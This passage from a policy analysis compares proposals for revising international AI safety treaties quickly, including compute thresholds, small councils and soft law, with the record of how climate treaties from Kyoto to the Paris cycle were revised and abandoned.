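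Finally, the COP, or a body beneath it, would need the power to change rules that bind the parties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for how often to revise compute thresholds. Miotti and Wasil propose a meeting of the parties at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler suggest revisions as often as "every couple of months". A full COP could hardly meet that often. Domestic lawmakers have faced the same problem, and the EU AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and a vetoed California bill all left revisions to officials. Revising a treaty at a similar speed would also require delegation, but governments are usually more comfortable delegating to their own officials than to an international agency.

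### When the first step becomes the last

Critics of framework conventions worry that states will sign the vague text, take the credit and never agree on the protocols. Villalobos and Maas also warn that a weak convention could create an "illusion of comprehensive international regulation" and crowd out better solutions. They respond with the hybrid design, in which some specific duties and a basic verification system would bind the parties as soon as the convention entered into force, and those duties would remain even if no protocol followed.

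A hybrid text is a good answer to the objection that a framework convention is empty, but it makes the first agreement harder to reach. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest leaving most institutions out of the convention so that states will sign it quickly. Governments are likely to argue longer over a hybrid text that settles more at the start.

A binding duty can also lose its effect over time. For instance, a compute threshold fixed in the convention would stay in force after it stopped being useful, unless the original text gave some body the power to revise it. The clause granting that power may matter more than any of the early red lines, but the governments that host frontier developers have the most reason to refuse it.

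## The case that a COP is too slow, and what its critics would use instead

Critics who think a COP would be too slow propose two kinds of alternative. Some doubt that any treaty can keep up with a fast-changing technology, and would rely on voluntary standards, national laws and agreements among a few states. Others still want a binding treaty, but would let a small council or a technical body change its limits without waiting for a conference of all the parties.

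### Treaties that technology leaves behind

*Jurisprudential space junk*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's essay on treaties and new technologies, compares obsolete treaties to debris in orbit, which is useless but which other craft still have to steer around. An obsolete treaty stays in force because amending or ending it requires much the same slow consent as making it did, and a government that prefers weak rules can point to it as proof that rules already exist.

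States have never amended the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, although it allows amendments. Harvard Gazette's *Updating Cold War-era Outer Space Treaty long overdue, but big hurdles loom* (2026) quotes an expert who thinks the era of treaty-making is "definitely over". For example, governments agree that operators should remove old satellites from orbit, but have no way to turn that agreement into binding law. The expert still favours a COP for space, because regular meetings could add detail to duties that states have already accepted. It is harder to hold both views about AI, because there is no global AI treaty whose duties a COP could develop.

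Arms control has a similar problem. *New types of weapons need new forms of governance* (2018), a post on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog, calls disarmament treaties and national export controls "poorly adapted" to systems that evolve rapidly and cross the traditional categories of weapon. It recommends supplementing the treaties with networks of other governance bodies.

Lawyers call the difficulty of keeping law up to date with technology the pacing problem. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that AI develops far faster than any traditional regulatory system can follow, and that governments hesitate to restrain a new technology while they are competing over it. Many AI risks also fall outside the remit of every existing agency. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach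 the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant gives nanotechnology as an example of the delay. About fifteen years earlier, some participants in discussions on nanotechnology had insisted that only binding law could govern it, but by 2021 the United States still had no law specific to it.

*Treaty Stasis* points out in reply that a treaty of general principles can still narrow the options when a technology appears that its drafters never considered. States then fill in the details by other means, such as declarations, but for AI those details are the part that goes out of date.

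*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and disputes that rapid technological change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, a belief it describes as "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". On this view, a slow legislature may spare a new technology from bad rules. The argument is strongest where courts can compensate people after something goes wrong, and much weaker for the catastrophic risks that most AI treaty proposals address, because nobody could repair the harm afterwards.

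### What 224 studies found about treaties

The broadest evidence on whether treaties work comes from a synthesis by Steven Hoffman, a professor at York University in Canada, and co-authors, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in August 2022. As Hoffman explains in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects quantitatively. It then pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. The treaties concerned the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance.

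Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no such benefit overall in the other five areas, and some treaties may have done harm. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the Kyoto Protocol did less well than the trade and finance treaties, and that the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child probably increased child labour. The child labour result is odd enough to raise doubts about how well the original studies separated a treaty's effects from the circumstances in which states joined it.

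The team also looked at treaty design. It found a link between effectiveness and enforcement mechanisms, but none between effectiveness and procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency. In their policy brief, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman therefore recommend enforcement as a way to make future treaties more effective.

This is a serious warning for anyone planning an AI treaty, but it is weaker evidence against a COP in particular, because the synthesis did not measure how quickly states revised their treaties. A treaty may fail because its duties were weak from the start, in which case faster revision would not have saved it. An average for a whole policy area can also hide a few successes, which drafters of an AI treaty would presumably copy.

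Hoffman reports that effective treaties worked mainly through socialisation, meaning that states came to share expectations about how to behave. The studies found much smaller effects from ratification and none from entry into force. If that holds for AI, the months between a rule's adoption and its entry into force may matter less than lawyers tend to assume, because governments that intend to comply will start early. But the treaties in the synthesis mostly had weak enforcement, and states are unlikely to adopt a compute limit that costs a company billions of dollars just because other states have.

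### Voluntary standards and smaller groups

Marchant prefers soft law, which covers guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that nobody can enforce directly in court. Soft law is quick to write, easy to revise and not confined to one country. Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, compiled a database of 634 soft law programmes on AI and assessed each against more than 100 criteria. Governments had set up more of these programmes than any other kind of organisation.

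Scholefield and colleagues describe several international versions. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment envision a "regime complex", in which different states join different institutions and start with declarations and non-binding agreements. They think a treaty is not feasible for now because states are competing geopolitically and economically, the United States, China and the European Union take different approaches, and negotiation is slow. Roberts and colleagues would add an expert body to identify common goals and help the institutions exchange information.

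Technical standards are another possibility. The main international standards organisations already have a joint committee on AI. Kristina Fort proposes that AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, should also write standards. Fort expects them to work faster than the joint committee, though other states may see their standards as less legitimate. Most proposals for speeding up international rules face this trade-off, because the quickest bodies tend to have the fewest members.

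Trager and colleagues want a new international organisation to certify countries that meet common standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The proposal uses trade and enforcement, the two features that looked most promising in the PNAS synthesis. The organisation could revise its standards without a treaty amendment, but every participating country would still need domestic law to restrict the trade.

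A small group of states could also control what others need to build advanced AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons, describes one such proposal, "Chips for Peace". Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together deny chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. Hatz notes that such clubs risk deepening the division between technologically advanced countries and the rest, a criticism that the nuclear regime has also faced.

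### What keeps a voluntary rule in place

Soft law is easy to update because it isn't binding, but that also makes it easy to drop. A company that has promised to test its models can withdraw the promise when a competitor gets ahead, and no foreign government can hold it to the old wording. About two-thirds of the soft-law programmes in Marchant's own database had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

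Marchant replies that soft law works when it is enforced indirectly. The leading journals in stem cell research, for example, publish only work that follows agreed standards, so scientists whose careers depend on publishing there have to comply. Insurers can refuse to cover companies that ignore a guideline, and courts may hold a company liable for departing from established practice. Companies may also follow voluntary standards for self-driving cars because they fear stricter laws.

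Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the journals. A developer does not need a publisher's approval to sell a model. Suppliers of chips or computing power would have more leverage, but using it would mean turning away some of their largest customers, which they would probably do only if a government required it. In the Carnegie Council article, Marchant concedes that AI is a harder case because some guidelines would reduce the profits of the companies that followed them.

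Defenders of soft law can point out that states abandon treaties too. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper by Lennart Finke, describes the United States' 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had restricted missile defences. But treaties usually require notice of withdrawal, and Finke cites an analysis of 86 international agreements in which most of the notice periods were longer than four months. That gives the other parties time to respond, whereas a company can rewrite its safety policy within a day.

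Voluntary rules are therefore most useful for work that companies already have some reason to do, such as agreeing on test methods. Test methods are also what goes out of date soonest. Voluntary rules look inadequate for a limit that each developer would gain by breaking.

### A treaty run by a two-member council

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft of a treaty with a small decision-making body. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI. The agreement would halt progress, probably for decades, towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the scale of models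 that were leading when the draft was written, such as DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General would coordinate inspections, approve training methods and update the limits. Scher and colleagues reason that the agreement will be most responsive if few parties have to consent to a change.

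| Term | Starting point | Who can change it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training compute | Ban above 10²⁴ operations; monitoring above 10²² | The technical body | Either Council member can veto |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban above 10²³ operations | The technical body | Either Council member can veto |
| Largest group of chips allowed outside monitored sites | Equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | The technical body | Either Council member can veto |
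| Boundaries of banned and controlled research | Research that advances general AI or undermines verification | The technical body | Either Council member can veto |
| The articles, including their purposes and the governance structure | The text as agreed | The Council | Both members must agree |

The Director-General could immediately change the compute limits, the chip limit or the research boundaries if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. By METR's latest estimate, time horizons grow by about a fifth in 30 days, so this procedure is easily fast enough, and no COP could act as quickly.

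A change made this quickly may be temporary, though. Suppose a more efficient training method appears and the Director-General cuts the main limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²³. If the United States refuses to approve the cut because it would stop an American company's project, the old limit returns a month later. The draft doesn't forbid the Director-General from issuing the same change again, but a government that had just rejected it would be very unlikely to see the second one as legitimate.

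The procedure for routine changes is less clear. One article has the technical body "propose" changes to technical definitions, while others allow it to make changes subject to a veto. If the body can only propose, a change might need both governments' approval. A veto procedure would be much faster, because a change would stand if neither government objected, so an undecided government could not delay it. An actual treaty would need to settle which procedure applies, since the revision time depends on it.

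All parties would attend a review conference three years after the agreement entered into force, and every three years after that. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI changes rapidly, and they say the interval may need to be shorter. The conference would assess how the agreement was working, but only the Council could amend it. Other states could recommend amendments, which the Council would have to consider but could reject.

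### Slowing the technology to suit the treaty

The same draft also reduces the need for revision by banning research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs ten times the limit when the agreement starts would fall within it about eleven months before the first review conference. The chip limit would have to fall too. Sixteen chips would become about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three, when inspectors would have to monitor single machines.

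An average rate of progress can also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A treaty body that cut its limit by two-thirds each year would keep up with the average, but another invention of that size could leave the limit far too high.

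If the ban on research worked, a slow treaty body would have much less to do. It would also have better information, because developers would have to give the technical body their code and data before any monitored run, and the technical body could test the resulting models to see what a given amount of computation now achieved. This would help a COP track how fast efficiency was improving, which secrecy would otherwise hide.

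This is a logical answer to the problem of pace, but states would have to accept far more than a revisable threshold. They would need to police scientific research, open their largest computing sites to inspectors and, as a last resort, tolerate attacks on facilities that broke the rules. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist, and set out a sequence of smaller steps that begins with transparency. A treaty limited to the early steps would leave most research unrestricted, so its limits would go out of date at the usual speed.

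### Revision by testers, or by the parties after five years

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, would not restrict research but would require strict oversight of models above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes would set and revise that threshold, decide how to count the computation and add other measures if they proved useful. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, the states would have to make its developer pause.

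The institutes already test advanced models, so the people who noticed that a threshold was out of date could also change it. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote the proposal, there were institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official national institute, although researchers had identified five organisations that together did similar work. However, the proposal has no voting rule. If all of the institutes had to agree, they could stall much as a COP does. If a majority sufficed, foreign officials could change the law for a country's largest companies without its consent. Choosing between these rules would probably be the hardest part of the negotiation.

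*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* addresses how to loosen an agreement that limits training compute, a question most proposals neglect. None of the treaties Finke surveyed contains specific criteria for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. The parties would have to accept these conditions, so the organisation could not impose ones that were too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of states might be enough if unanimity looked too unlikely.

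The outcome when the parties fail to agree may matter more than who votes. Scher and colleagues' draft would keep the existing limits in force, which favours governments that want strict rules, at least until technical progress makes the limits ineffective. Finke's recommendation could let the whole agreement end, which favours governments that want to resume development. A developer that expected this outcome could spend the agreement's final year buying chips and preparing a large training run, a danger Finke recognises in fixed time limits.

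Finke's recommendation also has no matching procedure for lowering the limit. If the threefold yearly gain continued, a given amount of computation would achieve after five years what takes about 240 times as much at the start. The agreement would therefore loosen continuously without any vote.

The proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let parties leave on four months' notice so that they could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Four months is roughly how long the fastest builder of a frontier data centre has needed. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and a departing state would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips. Finke's clause would be much easier for a government to sign, but it would give the remaining parties only four months to react, about the time in which AI time horizons now double.

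### Rules that most states did not vote for

A council of two countries would ask more than 190 others to follow limits that those others had no power to set or block. In Scher and colleagues' draft, these include the chip limit, which would apply to a university in Brazil and a laboratory in California alike. Each country would have agreed to the procedure when it joined, but domestic courts can still be reluctant to apply later changes. In 2006, a United States appeals court declined to treat later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties as enforceable domestic law.

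The history of nuclear arms control gives the objection some support. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. They consider a comparable AI agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean and why restraint would benefit them.

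Scher and colleagues reply that the United States and China must agree in any case, because no AI treaty could work without them. They expect the two countries to bring in most others with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or with sanctions where necessary. The Council could also admit new members and invite other parties to its debates. Every party would have a representative in the division that defines restricted research. The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a plainly unequal bargain can attract nearly every country.

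That precedent applies only in part, because states that gave up nuclear weapons could read the terms before they signed, and two governments could not later rewrite those terms by themselves. Admitting more members to the Council would make it more legitimate, but each new member would also have a veto.

As a compromise, all the parties might set a range at a COP and let the smaller body make changes within it. For example, the conference could authorise a council to lower the compute threshold to any figure between 10²⁶ and 10²⁴ operations, and require a full vote for anything beyond that. States would then know in advance how strict a threshold the council could impose. If AI progress called for a threshold outside the range, the change would still have to wait for a COP.

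### Four points on which the views part

Marchant treats slow change as a lasting feature of binding law, while Villalobos and Maas think good treaty design can reduce the delay. The draft with a 30-day emergency power shows that a fast procedure is easy to write. Treaty records would show whether states have ever agreed to anything close to it and used it against a reluctant party.

Requiring fewer governments to agree helps if the main obstacle is a consensus rule among nearly 200 delegations. If the obstacle is competition between the largest powers, as Klein and Patrick believe, a council of the United States and China would stall over the most important decisions. In that case, changing the voting rule would achieve little unless it allowed the other parties to bind those two.

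Scholefield and colleagues would have the institutes that test AI systems also revise the rules, which removes a step between a finding and a rule. They acknowledge that testing is an immature science, and quote the United Kingdom's institute as saying that its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Even a body that could lower a threshold overnight would need evidence for the change, and a government that opposed it could demand more.

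**Writing obligations that need little revision.** Finke suggests that limits based on dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help, might never need relaxing, because they describe the danger directly. Scher and colleagues would also prefer capability limits, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so they use computation instead, which inspectors can count in advance. Drafters could also try a formula that lowers the threshold automatically, if they could find a measure that developers cannot easily manipulate.

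## How climate obligations were revised from Kyoto to the Paris cycle

The climate COP has met almost every year since 1995, and its parties have tried most of the available ways to tighten their obligations. They have written two new treaties, amended one of them, asked governments to renew their own pledges, and adopted a lot of political language. In the table below, revision time runs from when the parties formally agree to negotiate a change (the mandate) until the change becomes binding.

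| Revision | Mandate | Adoption | Binding from | Negotiation | Ratification | Revision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 32 months | 86 months | 118 months |
| Doha Amendment | December 2005 | December 2012 | December 2020 | 84 months | 97 months | 181 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 48 months | 11 months | 59 months |

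### From the Berlin Mandate to the Kyoto Protocol

The 1992 climate convention committed developed countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The parties had to review that commitment at their first session, in Berlin in 1995. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's edition of *The Kyoto Protocol*, they decided the commitment was inadequate. They then adopted the Berlin Mandate, which began negotiations on stronger commitments for developed countries. This part of the process was quick, coming only about a year after the convention entered into force.

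A working group held eight sessions and sent a text to the third COP, in Kyoto, which adopted the protocol by consensus. Industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. The process took 32 months, which is reasonably quick for binding limits that affect whole economies.

Ratification took almost three times as long. To take effect, the protocol needed at least 55 parties to ratify it, including developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% of those emissions and Russia about 17%. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, because the other developed countries accounted for only about 47%. Russia did not ratify until November 2004.

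The emissions condition made sense because few governments wanted to accept costly limits while their largest competitors stayed out. Drafters of an AI treaty might want a similar condition, such as ratification by the countries that host most of the world's frontier computing power. But computing power is concentrated in fewer countries than emissions were, so such a condition could easily give one government a veto.

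Parts of the protocol were already dated when it took effect in 2005. It required developed countries to show "demonstrable progress" by that same year. Its emission limits applied only from 2008, nearly thirteen years after Berlin.

The Kyoto Protocol let its parties revise some technical rules without ratification, including how to compare the warming effects of different gases. A revision could affect only the targets for later periods, so a government's target wouldn't change after it had planned for it. AI developers would probably want the same protection for a training run already under way, but a five-year freeze on how to count computation would defeat the purpose of revising the rules.

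### The Doha Amendment

The Kyoto Protocol's first targets expired at the end of 2012. Article 3(9) required the parties to set later targets by amending Annex B, the list of national targets, and to begin considering them at least seven years before the first ones expired. The parties began on schedule in December 2005 and adopted the Doha Amendment seven years later, on 8 December 2012, 23 days before the deadline.

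The targets were hard to change even though they were in an annex, because the drafters had not applied tacit acceptance to Annex B. Any new target needed the written consent of the country concerned, and then three-fourths of the protocol's parties, or 144 according to the UNFCCC, had to accept the amendment.

IISD (2016) counted only 70 ratifications of the Doha Amendment after nearly four years. Nigeria supplied the 144th, the last one needed, on 2 October 2020, within hours of the deadline (Climate Home News, *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash*, 2020). The amendment took effect ninety days later, on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period for which it set targets.

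The Doha rule counted every party equally, so no large emitter could block the amendment alone, but the outcome depended on many countries with little at stake. IISD lists fifteen acceptances from August 2019 onwards, from countries such as Angola, Bolivia, Jordan and Zambia. None of the fifteen had an emissions target under the amendment, so their governments had little reason either to oppose it or to accept it quickly. An AI treaty that required three-fourths of its parties to ratify a new compute threshold might similarly have to wait for dozens of countries without frontier developers.

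The delay did less damage than its length suggests because the European Union had already put its cuts into its own law, and any party could apply the amendment provisionally. The participating countries also raised their joint goal to 18% below 1990 levels, a much larger cut than in the first period. But Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new targets, so the stricter goal covered fewer countries. The parties never agreed on a third period. Since the start of 2021, neither Kyoto nor Paris has set a binding numerical limit on any country's emissions.

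### Why Paris took effect within a year

States adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force less than a year later, according to the United Nations' *ClimateChange*. As with Kyoto, entry into force required ratification by 55 parties and a 55% share of emissions, but Paris used global emissions, so developing countries' ratifications counted towards that share. China and the United States, which together produced nearly two-fifths of global emissions, joined on the same day in September 2016.

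A double threshold therefore does not have to cause a long delay. The more important difference was probably that Paris let each government set its own target and, unlike Kyoto, did not make the target binding. Largely for this reason, President Barack Obama could accept the agreement without a Senate vote. Kyoto never had a realistic chance of Senate approval.

In exchange, the parties gave up collective control over national targets. If a government files a weak plan, the COP can express concern and ask for a better one, but it cannot write one itself. The International Court of Justice narrowed governments' discretion somewhat in its 2025 advisory opinion, holding that a government must do its utmost to make its plan as ambitious as possible. A court might enforce that standard against a government some years later, but the COP still has no procedure for correcting the plan.

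Paris was quick only after its adoption. The negotiations had begun in Durban in December 2011, so the whole process took 59 months.

### The five-year cycle

The Paris Agreement's main advance over Kyoto was to schedule its own updates. The parties no longer need a new mandate each time, because the agreement commits them to a repeating cycle:

1. In the global stocktake, the parties assess their collective progress towards the agreement's goals. They completed the first in 2023 and repeat it every five years. The stocktake does not grade individual countries.
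2. Each party uses the results to prepare a new NDC. The parties decided that plans should arrive 9 to 12 months before the relevant COP session, according to UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025). For the 2025 session, that meant February 2025, and the new plans set targets for 2035.
3. The secretariat adds up the plans and estimates their combined effect. Parties also report every two years on what they have done, and experts review those reports. A compliance committee can pursue a party that has not filed a plan, but it cannot punish the party or rule that a plan is too weak.
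4. Each new plan is expected to go beyond the previous one, which the agreement calls progression. The next stocktake then considers whether the plans are enough in total.

The first stocktake ended in December 2023, so governments had fourteen months to turn its findings into plans. That is fast compared with the Doha Amendment but slow for AI, and the plans could still be weak or late.

### Early requests and late plans

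The parties tried to speed up the cycle almost as soon as it began. In Glasgow in 2021, they asked governments to revisit and strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2022 rather than wait for the next round. About two dozen had filed new or updated plans by September 2022, and UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) counted 20 more over the next year. Fewer than a quarter of the 195 parties had therefore responded by nine months after the deadline, and not all of the updated plans were stronger.

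The regular round drew far more plans, but most were late.

| Date | Parties with a new plan | Time since the February 2025 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | Nearly 8 months |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 9 months |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | Nearly 11 months |
| August 2026 | 154 | 18 months |
| 9 November 2026 | 163 | 21 months |

The jump in autumn 2025 was smaller than it looks. Mongabay India's *As global emissions start to drop* (2025) reports that the increase to 113 parties came from only 22 new submissions, including the European Union's joint plan, which counts for 28 parties. Still, the approaching COP in Belém seems to have served as a second deadline. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) attributes a surge of filings that November to political momentum before the summit. It adds that more than 50 other parties expected to file there postponed their plans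 until 2026.

The compliance committee had little success with parties that missed the deadline. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reports that 45 parties still had no new plan when the committee met in July 2026. Twelve of them had ignored its repeated attempts to find out why. By 9 November, 163 of the 194 remaining parties had filed plans, according to UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 summit in Antalya. That is 84%, a high rate for a duty with no penalty.

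Participation is a poor guide to ambition, however. The secretariat's 2026 report covered 154 countries and estimated that their plans would cut global emissions by 6% between 2019 and 2035. The cut would be 9% if countries also met their conditional targets, such as those that depend on outside funding. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) compares these figures with the 60% cut that scientists consider necessary to limit warming to 1.5°C and the 37% needed for 2°C.

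The estimate had been 10% in October 2025, before many of the plans had arrived and while the United States was still included. The secretariat modelled the missing pledges at that time, which suggests it expected better ones. The share of global emissions covered by new plans also fell, even though more governments had filed. It was about 78% at the end of 2025, by UNDP's count, and 71% for the 154 countries in the 2026 report, presumably because the American plan no longer counted.

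In an AI treaty, a filing rate of 84% would mean little if the missing 16% included a country with leading developers.

### How much of the fall in projected warming is due to the treaty

The best argument for the Paris model is that the outlook has improved since states adopted it. The COP31 draft describes a fall in expected warming from more than 4°C before Paris, "according to some projections", to about 2.6°C if governments fully implement their plans. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, Stiell (2026), who heads the secretariat, gives the treaty process much of the credit. He wrote on 3 December that the world would be headed for "well over 4C" without UN-convened climate cooperation.

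That comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Other projections from 2015 were closer to 3.5°C, so the improvement depends heavily on the starting figure. The 2.6°C figure is also based on governments keeping their promises. Under current policies, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026).

Even without a treaty, cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries would have reduced emissions. Stiell notes that more than 90% of new renewable power projects now generate cheaper electricity than fossil fuels. Paris may have helped lower costs by leading investors to expect demand to grow, but several governments had subsidised these technologies long before 2015. Air pollution and energy security gave countries further reasons to adopt them.

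Emissions have also grown more slowly since Paris. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) gives average growth of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. The treaty may have contributed to the slowdown, but falling technology costs fit the timing just as well, and the later period includes the pandemic.

In November 2025, the secretariat estimated that emissions in 2035 would be about 12% below 2019 levels with the new plans and 20–48% above them without, according to IISD. This comparison measures how much the plans promise, but not how much governments would have done anyway, because many plans include policies already adopted for domestic reasons.

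Small changes from year to year are also hard to interpret. In 2025, UNEP lowered its warming projection for fully implemented pledges from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C, but 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* (2025). The 2026 projection rose to 2.6°C. ABC News reports the rise as 0.1°C, while Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026) gives 0.3°C. These figures match the distances from the top and bottom of the 2025 range, respectively.

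The first full turn of the Paris cycle, from the 2023 stocktake to the 2035 plans, seems to have added very little to earlier improvement. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, finds that climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years". Its warming projection based on 2030 and 2035 targets stayed at 2.6°C after the new round of plans. The treaty probably contributed to the earlier improvement, though nobody has shown how much.

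### Binding targets, self-set pledges and political language

In most years, the COP also adopts a broad political decision, often called a cover decision. It needs no ratification, so the parties can respond to events at their next meeting. The Glasgow request of 2021 was made in a cover decision. The outcome of the first stocktake, adopted in Dubai in 2023, similarly called on parties to contribute to a transition away from fossil fuels, wording that no earlier COP had been able to agree on.

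These decisions are mostly requests to governments, and adopting them requires consensus. The COP31 draft would have requested parties to "revisit and strengthen" their NDCs before the second stocktake ends in 2028, almost repeating the Glasgow request. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the parties never adopted it because the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the wider package.

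Political language can still matter, as the International Court of Justice showed when it used the 1.5°C decisions. The COP31 draft also cites the secretariat's finding that the new national plans show "positive uptake" of the stocktake's outcomes.

The climate record therefore contains updating at three quite different speeds.

| What changes | How often or how fast | What happened | Main weakness |
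|---|---|---|---|
| Binding targets | 118 months for Kyoto, 181 for Doha | Agreed cuts rose from 5% to 18%, for fewer countries | Ratification, and targets that expire |
| Self-set pledges | Every five years, or earlier if a government chooses | 163 of 194 parties filed within 35 months of the stocktake | Each government chooses its own target |
| Political language | Usually every year | New goals and requests, with no adopted cover decision in 2026 | Governments can ignore it |

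An AI treaty could require its parties to publish a compute threshold and update it every six months, with an automatic default for any government that missed the date. The Paris cycle has no such default, so a party that files nothing keeps its old plan and loses little by delaying. If a late government had to apply the strictest threshold that any other party had published, for example, it would have a strong reason to file on time. But governments would also have a strong reason not to join, and might accept only a milder default.

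### Leaving a climate treaty

A party can drop its obligations much faster than the COP can tighten them. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the UN climate convention itself, a party can withdraw by giving one year's notice once the treaty has been in force for that party for three years. It does not need the other parties' approval.

Canada used its right to withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011. Its emissions were far above its target, and the government argued that complying would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on emission credits from abroad. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the first commitment period ended, so Canada escaped the consequences of missing a target it had accepted ten years earlier. The other parties could not use the binding target, reporting system or compliance procedure to hold a government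 that was prepared to leave.

The United States never ratified Kyoto and has left Paris twice. Its first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, more than three years after President Donald Trump announced it, because of the waiting period for new parties. The country rejoined on 19 February 2021, according to 21st Century Chronicle. The waiting period had passed by the second Trump administration, and the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025), records a withdrawal notification on 27 January 2025 that took effect exactly a year later.

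The second US withdrawal removed the pledge the Biden administration made in 2024. UNEP's lead author told the Associated Press that the change in American policy would probably add 0.1°C to warming by 2100, while Climate Action Tracker estimates 0.06–0.07°C from removing the country's targets. Much of this added warming was already likely because the new administration did not intend to meet the targets. Withdrawal formalized the change and ended the country's duty to submit a new plan.

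No climate COP has tightened a binding emissions target within twelve months. The remaining parties could therefore learn of a withdrawal but be unable to revise their own targets before it took effect. In an AI treaty, they might want to tighten controls on exports to the departing state or loosen limits that would put their own companies at a disadvantage. A notice period would protect them only if they could make those changes before it ended.

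The United States is also leaving the climate convention. It gave notice on 27 February 2026, and its withdrawal will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It was therefore still a party in early December 2026, although it sent no delegation to Antalya. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* describes the United States as the first country to announce that it would leave the convention.

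This exit may be harder to reverse. President Joe Biden could bring the country back into Paris within a month of taking office because it was still a party to the convention, as any country joining Paris must be. Gelles and Friedman (2026), in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, report that some negotiators already hope for a return if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028. That president would first have to rejoin the convention, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be valid.

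## Whether the consensus rule or conflicting interests cause the stalls

The climate COP decides by consensus, so a government that dislikes a decision can usually block it and seldom has to leave the treaty. Many campaigners blame this rule for three decades of weak texts. Defenders of consensus reply that a vote would only hide disagreements that the parties have to settle anyway. The failure of COP31 in November 2026 is a useful test, although the two sides disagree about how many countries supported each position.

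### Why the climate COP does not vote

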